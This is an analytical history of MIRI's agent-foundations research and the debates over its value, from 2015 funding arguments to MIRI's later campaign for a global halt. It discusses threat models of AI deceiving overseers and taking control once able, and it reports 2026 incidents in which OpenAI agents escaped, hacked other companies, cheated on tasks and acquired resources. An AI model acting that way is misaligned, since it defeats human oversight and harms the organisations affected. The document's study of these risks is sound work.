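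Dewey's main reason was that another approach looked better. Following Christiano, he hoped to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. Such a system would not need a perfect picture of human values. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed, and that a system that starts out roughly right will ask questions and let people correct it. This approach also fitted the machine learning of the time, so it was likely to apply to early advanced systems. If it turned out to need HRAD, Dewey expected failures in weaker systems to give some warning, though he admitted that some failures would appear only in very capable ones.

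Dewey estimated that if HRAD reached a high level of maturity while people did relatively little other alignment research, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping AI researchers build aligned systems in time. He lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent after accounting for other research, because HRAD adds little wherever the alternatives succeed.

These are rough figures, and Dewey did not calculate one from the other. He was about 75 per cent confident that other research was more promising. A quarter of 20 per cent is 5 per cent, so the higher figure makes sense only if the two questions are linked, for example because HRAD is more likely to help if learning from people runs into trouble. Both figures assume that HRAD matures, so the chance that a given grant would be useful was lower still.

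Even so, Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work", because a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly with a catastrophic risk is worth a lot and few other funders were likely to pay for it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for finding out whether he was wrong.

### Soares's reply

Soares called the four steps a decent summary but changed the third. He wrote that many mistakes that seem small early in the design make a system extremely difficult to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can overwrite adjacent memory, and attackers still exploit this decades later.

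Soares did not think an AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe before anyone ran it. He thought a design with a serious flaw would most likely not work. Another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought it would most likely be because the team could not build the AI at all, or because it could see that its AI was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

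This brings Soares closer to Dewey than the four steps suggest. If most serious misalignment is visible, developers get some of the warning Dewey was counting on. They still disagreed about timing. Dewey expected researchers to notice the gap and fill it, while Soares thought this kind of understanding was particularly hard to put together late in development.

Soares argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible plans. He thought probability theory was a better precedent, since machine learning researchers regularly use it to justify their methods. Probability theory is a fair example of theory helping practice, but it isn't a complete description of an AI system, which is what Dewey had asked for.

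Soares also wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. But his example was logical uncertainty, and he had no particular failure in mind there, just as in the essay. This confused Dewey, who asked for one or two foreseeable failures that some HRAD topic would address.

The answer listed three failures: a system that steers towards extreme solutions, a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak, and a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers. MIRI expected HRAD to help with many such failures at once, by improving people's general understanding of the first advanced systems, but there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure. Dewey said he would think about it. The answer shows that MIRI had specific dangers in mind, but it doesn't explain how a better theory of, say, counterfactual reasoning would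 make any of them less likely.

### Larger grants, same doubts

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, enough for about half its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives reasons narrower than a change of mind. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed the work on logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety and worried less that a big one would look like an outsized endorsement.

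On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, which is compatible with Dewey's 10 per cent. In 2019 it saw the pros and cons much as before and added $2.65 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) repeats that assessment for a further $7.7 million, an amount set by a committee's combined judgements. The four grants total about $14.6 million, and Open Philanthropy never announced that the main objection had been answered.

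### Four arguments for the same research

Part of the trouble was that people were defending and attacking different claims. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four:

- **Incidental utility:** HRAD teaches us something useful for safety, whether or not other research would teach us more.
- **Deconfusion:** clearer concepts of reasoning and agency will help people align AI, even if no exact theory comes out of the work.
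- **Precise specification:** HRAD can produce a theory exact enough to build an aligned system from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** HRAD can produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given AI will do, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands.

Each of these except incidental utility includes the further claim that alignment is hopeless without HRAD. The last two differ in how many AI systems we must understand well enough to predict how they will act. Precise specification requires this understanding for one advanced system, and its builders can choose a design with that in mind. Prediction requires it for every AI system.

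Wei Dai's objection, which applies to all four, is that HRAD might speed up AI capabilities, leaving less time for alignment or putting capabilities further ahead of it. Dai has also argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI could fail, but he gave the risk of speeding up capabilities as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

Richard Ngo objected to the case for deconfusion by pointing out that other research, including safety work on machine learning, also makes people less confused. Rohin Shah's objection was more basic. He argued that a precise theory, like those in physics, can support several layers of theory built on top of it, while an imprecise one is useful only for the layer directly above. He thought MIRI's theories would always be imprecise and would have to be applied to advanced AI through machine learning, which added at least one layer too many.

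How much this matters depends on how much accuracy is lost at each step. If a rough theory gives good guidance four times in five, two steps still give good guidance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, which would be well worth having. Shah presumably expected much heavier losses because MIRI's research was so far from ordinary machine learning. One reply was that engineers can build on imperfect parts if they know how imperfect the parts are, as when a computer keeps working after some of its transistors fail. Shah answered that theories of deep learning rarely come with error estimates tight enough for that, and he would be surprised if theories of rationality did. He held the view with weak confidence.

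Shah also rejected precise specification because he didn't expect an exact theory of rationality. Christiano had a similar intuition that the details of good reasoning are messy. Dewey had doubts about applying such a theory even if someone found it, and those doubts count against both precise specification and prediction.

Two years before the paper, Issa Rice had sorted the same arguments in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), and several of the people involved replied. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought deconfusion and precise specification sounded about right, but did not expect a theory that predicts arbitrary systems while advanced AI is still new. Vanessa Kosoy called prediction too ambitious because, by a theorem in computer science, no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has some interesting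 property. But John Wentworth was mainly working towards prediction and expected to succeed.

Shah made an exception to his objection for correcting the idea that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI. He considered this important, and it bears directly on AI safety without depending on a chain of theories. He was also more optimistic about Kosoy's research, which aims at guarantees for the system people will eventually build. One of Kosoy's fallback plans is to prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue that a practical one resembles it closely enough. There is a partial precedent in Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards that has a proof that it converges on the right answer. Its practical relative, deep Q-learning, was designed by analogy with it, which is a stronger connection than Dewey found for AIXI. But deep Q-learning uses a neural network and has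 no such proof.

Shah's objection and Dai's are also in tension, because a theory too remote from machine learning to make it safer is probably too remote to speed it up by much. A critic could worry about both, but more confidence in one objection should mean less confidence in the other.

### Which of these does the essay argue for?

In the essay on MIRI's site, Soares mostly seeks deconfusion. He describes the goal as "shared language and tools" for designing powerful AI and for judging the designs, and he wants to understand systems well enough to "justifiably conclude that they can be aligned in the first place". The diamond benchmark adds some precise specification, because it requires one reliable program. Soares doesn't promise in the essay to predict what an arbitrary AI will do, so Kosoy's theorem doesn't count against his goal.

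In the essay, Soares claims more than incidental utility, since he did not think anyone could safely skip the basic insights. But he never writes that alignment is impossible without them, so he has less to defend than he would under Rice and Manheim's versions.

Shah's objection is the most serious for the essay, because Soares counts the theory's abstractness in its favour, while Shah argues that rough abstractions become less useful the further they are from what they are applied to. Soares could answer with an exact theory, which he hoped for when he called the work formalisable, but he would have to show that one exists. Dai's objection also applies, and Soares nearly concedes it in his footnote on logical uncertainty.

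Dewey's preference for learning from people weakens Soares's case less, because Soares's definition of alignment research includes studying how to direct an AI through human examples and approval. Soares also wanted the field to grow outside MIRI. A footnote to *MIRI's Approach* mentions that others advocated reducing the alignment problem to predicting human behaviour. A reader in 2017 could have accepted everything Dewey wrote, agreed with Soares that the field needed to grow, and funded Christiano.

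## What happened to MIRI's plan and to the assumptions behind it?

In 2017 MIRI started a second research programme alongside agent foundations. MIRI described it in the 2018 update that introduced the word "deconfusion". MIRI still wanted to clear up basic concepts, but its researchers now wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

The most ambitious aim was an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. A network starts with more or less random numbers, and a program repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the network's errors. The result can be very capable, but nobody has decided what any of the numbers mean. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and aim from the start. It wasn't trying to beat machine learning at ordinary tasks,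 and Soares warned that the new algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

The programme was also easier to staff, because good engineers could contribute to it. Soares thought time was short, and he wrote that until then the only way MIRI had known to speed up its research was to hire a rare kind of mathematician.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless somebody specifically chose to release them. One reason was the risk, which also worried Wei Dai, that ideas about alignment could speed up AI capabilities. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether an idea would do this. The idea might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound through a calculation. For example, if the side of a square is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres, its area is between 8.41 and 9.61 square metres. This makes calculations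 more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing it is harmless. Or the idea might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

Researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, because they no longer shied away from ideas that might prove dangerous. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including that outside scientists would give less feedback and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

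### "Largely failed"

In a December 2020 update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Lack of money was probably not the cause, since MIRI had received more than $6 million that year.

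Somebody else should try the idea if MIRI had only made mistakes in carrying it out, but not if the theory was wrong. MIRI had not published the technical details, so outsiders could not tell which was the case. After three years, they had learned only that the method had not worked and that its inventors could not identify why.

Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Even so, MIRI did not try to expand the agent foundations team over the next two years.

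### From theory to a halt

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained why in January 2024. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

Bourgon's two reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public had responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan was even less likely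 to.

This reversed the priorities in the 2015 essay, where Soares had put strategy research behind alignment theory because other people were handling strategy. MIRI reasoned similarly in 2018, when it said that outreach already made up most of the work on AI safety and that its own time was better spent on the core problems.

In a 2022 post on other people's alignment plans, Soares was deeply pessimistic about coordination. He wrote that the chance to persuade AI companies not to race one another had passed "in, like, late 2015", when he published the essay. OpenAI's founders announced their company that December, though Soares doesn't say whether he had this in mind. He also thought that global regulation "can't be done", but encouraged people to prove him wrong. About a year later, global regulation was MIRI's main objective.

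MIRI made the switch because it had come to believe that the work on alignment theory would not be finished in time. The essay's argument would have justified the switch if the field had become crowded, but in 2022 Soares still thought that hardly anyone was working on the central problem.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the January update. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

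In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI called the team's work "stellar" and did not cite any flaw in the mathematics. The reason it gave was that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this type of work soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

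On LessWrong, a reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting people who could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and might sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations.

Another footnote to the January update gives part of the explanation. By then, Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt to align AI at their current level of ability. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by "uploading" people (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. A commenter on the update thought uploading was many decades away. If so, the halt would also have to last for decades, making an already difficult political project much harder.

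In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described its objective as "Shut it Down". Its governance researchers compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), including one much like the present and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They judged that only an "Off Switch and Halt" avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using existing safe AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also made the case to the general public in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

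In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service, and argued in *The Hill* that the US government should lead a global halt. That autumn it published memos for policymakers, including one on China's willingness to cooperate and another on why it may soon be impossible to shut down AI agents. In the history on its website, MIRI writes of its earlier decades, "Unfortunately, our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency."

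### What Soares still believed

Soares still held the diagnosis behind the essay in 2022. In his post that year, he asked whether each of about a dozen alignment plans dealt with what he calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to carry over to situations far outside its training but the goals its developers intended do not. His model is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving offspring, but once people were clever enough, they invented birth control. They also gained many of their abilities from culture and textbooks, not from their genes. Likewise, an AI might make its most important gains in ways that its developers' training could not easily correct.

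The diamond maker was still his test case, and he wrote that people had "basically no idea" how to build one. He thought plans to train a truthful AI relied on solving a harder version of the same problem. Diamond can be defined as an arrangement of carbon atoms, but defining "truthful" requires deciding which ways of influencing a listener count as manipulation.

Soares also still thought the problem was neglected, and he considered it only "normally hard". He expected research like agent foundations to take a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds at the previous decade's pace. But only three to six people were doing it, and he wondered what might happen with fifty. If progress scaled with the number of people, fifty would need 6 to 12 years. They would probably need longer, because MIRI had argued in 2018 that some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. When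 MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away. On those figures, even a large and immediate expansion might have come too late.

Soares's 2023 post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* raises a more serious problem for the 2015 plan. He still thought alignment would require a science of minds, which AI researchers had mostly stopped trying to build, but he now expected it to make AI more powerful well before it made AI safe. He argued that anyone who understood a trained network well enough to redirect it would first notice its inefficiencies, and somebody would fix them. This was one of his main reasons for calling on people to "stop entirely", though in 2015 the concern had appeared in a footnote about logical uncertainty.

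He also argued for a premise missing from the Moon comparison, that a theory has to work the first time. Suppose a town tests Bob's fitness to be dictator by letting him play dictator while everyone watches. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job. Once he commands the army, he has options he could not have had during the test. Soares thought a powerful AI would be in a similar position when it first had a real chance to take control. Predicting its behaviour from laboratory tests would mean trusting a new theory in conditions where no one had checked it.

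His example of a theory that fails in this way is Newtonian mechanics. At the 11 km/s of a Moon shot, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about one part in a billion. At half the speed of light it is 19 per cent too low, and before Einstein the only signs of a problem were small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit. The 2015 essay uses Newton's theory to get a rocket to the Moon, while the 2023 post uses it to show what can go wrong even after the theorists have succeeded. Soares advised keeping the first tasks modest, since Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit.

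One commenter thought it odd to say that AI had become less scientific just when researchers had machine intelligence to study. The commenter cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published data on wings was wrong and collected their own. On this account, they solved the problem of steering only after they had built gliders good enough to practise on. This is a good reply to the claim that theory has to come first, but it doesn't answer the story about Bob, because the brothers could crash a glider and build another.

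### The 2015 assumptions in 2026

Soares's first reason for preferring theory was that AI smarter than people might be many decades away and might look little like existing software. By MIRI's standards nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so events have not strictly refuted this. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a warning Anthropic added to its filing for a share offering, which says the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The models responsible are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method that was already standard in 2015.

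Soares once offered Jacob Cannell the idea of a big neural net trained for a long time as an unlikely answer. In his 2023 post, he described modern AI engineering in nearly the same words. Nobody could have been sure in 2015 that AI would be built this way, but people who chose to work on neural networks then were working on the right kind of system.

Soares was right that safety engineering would grow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that included the risks they would consider intolerable. In one newsletter, MIRI reported this pledge, the departure of its own agent foundations team, and OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team. OpenAI had set up that team less than a year earlier to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said it had struggled to get computing power.

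The incidents of 2026 suggest that this safety work was not good enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and in August it turned out to be much worse than the company's first statements had implied. The three are campaigning against the technology, but they link to accounts by OpenAI and by Hugging Face, one of the companies the agents hacked.

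Better engineering, including the early warnings Soares wanted in 2015, might have contained the agents or revealed the problem sooner. But it would not have explained why agents that OpenAI had trained to do useful work were coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. That question is closer to the problem of aiming an AI, which Soares expected people to overlook.

Companies have gone ahead with target selection without waiting for moral theory to mature. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, which it updated in autumn 2026.

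MIRI had also assumed that progress in theory would depend on a handful of unusual mathematicians. That looks doubtful now that AI can do mathematics at the highest level. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

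With a machine that can find proofs, researchers may no longer need decades to solve a problem in agent foundations, if they can state it as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis. But Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was still confused about how to state the alignment problem, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". The machine helps most once a problem has been stated. It could also help researchers state the problem by quickly showing that a proposed definition has absurd consequences, but someone would still have to judge whether the definition captures what people mean by an aligned AI.

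### Did the argument depend on the kind of AI?

In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the critic Clara Collier complains more broadly that the two "come to the exact same conclusions they always have", even though the book is about neural networks and Yudkowsky's early writing about AI risk described hand-coded systems. She also points out that he was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has admitted was a mistake.

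Collier expected Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the kind of AI makes no difference. She asked why, in that case, they spend a chapter on how developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it. They treat this as evidence that AI will have alien values, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft it. Collier thought the change might even be reassuring, because today's models learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking.

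In an online discussion of her review, Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, gave more or less the answer she expected, while stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky. He said the choice between hand-coded AI and deep learning "was never a crux". He argued that any system able to end wars or invent life-extending technology would be very hard to make safe, even if its builders understood every part, and that growing it instead of coding it by hand makes this harder still. He compared the argument to confidently predicting that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves.

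This defence of MIRI's belief in the danger is fair, and it also applies to the 2015 research. Soares looked for problems that would remain whatever architecture AI systems used, so the success of neural networks does not show that he chose the wrong ones. Collier's criticism also leaves out how much MIRI changed its plans, even though its view of the danger stayed much the same.

But Sabien's defence doesn't explain why theory should have come first. Soares had argued for that partly because he expected that future AI might look little like existing software. Sabien also allowed one exception, that a particular architecture might be what makes reliable alignment possible at all. That was the hope behind the 2017 programme. MIRI could be confident about the danger without knowing how people would build AI, but its plan for avoiding the danger depended on somebody building a kind of AI that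 people could understand. By the time MIRI gave up on designing that kind of AI, the industry had committed itself to gradient descent.
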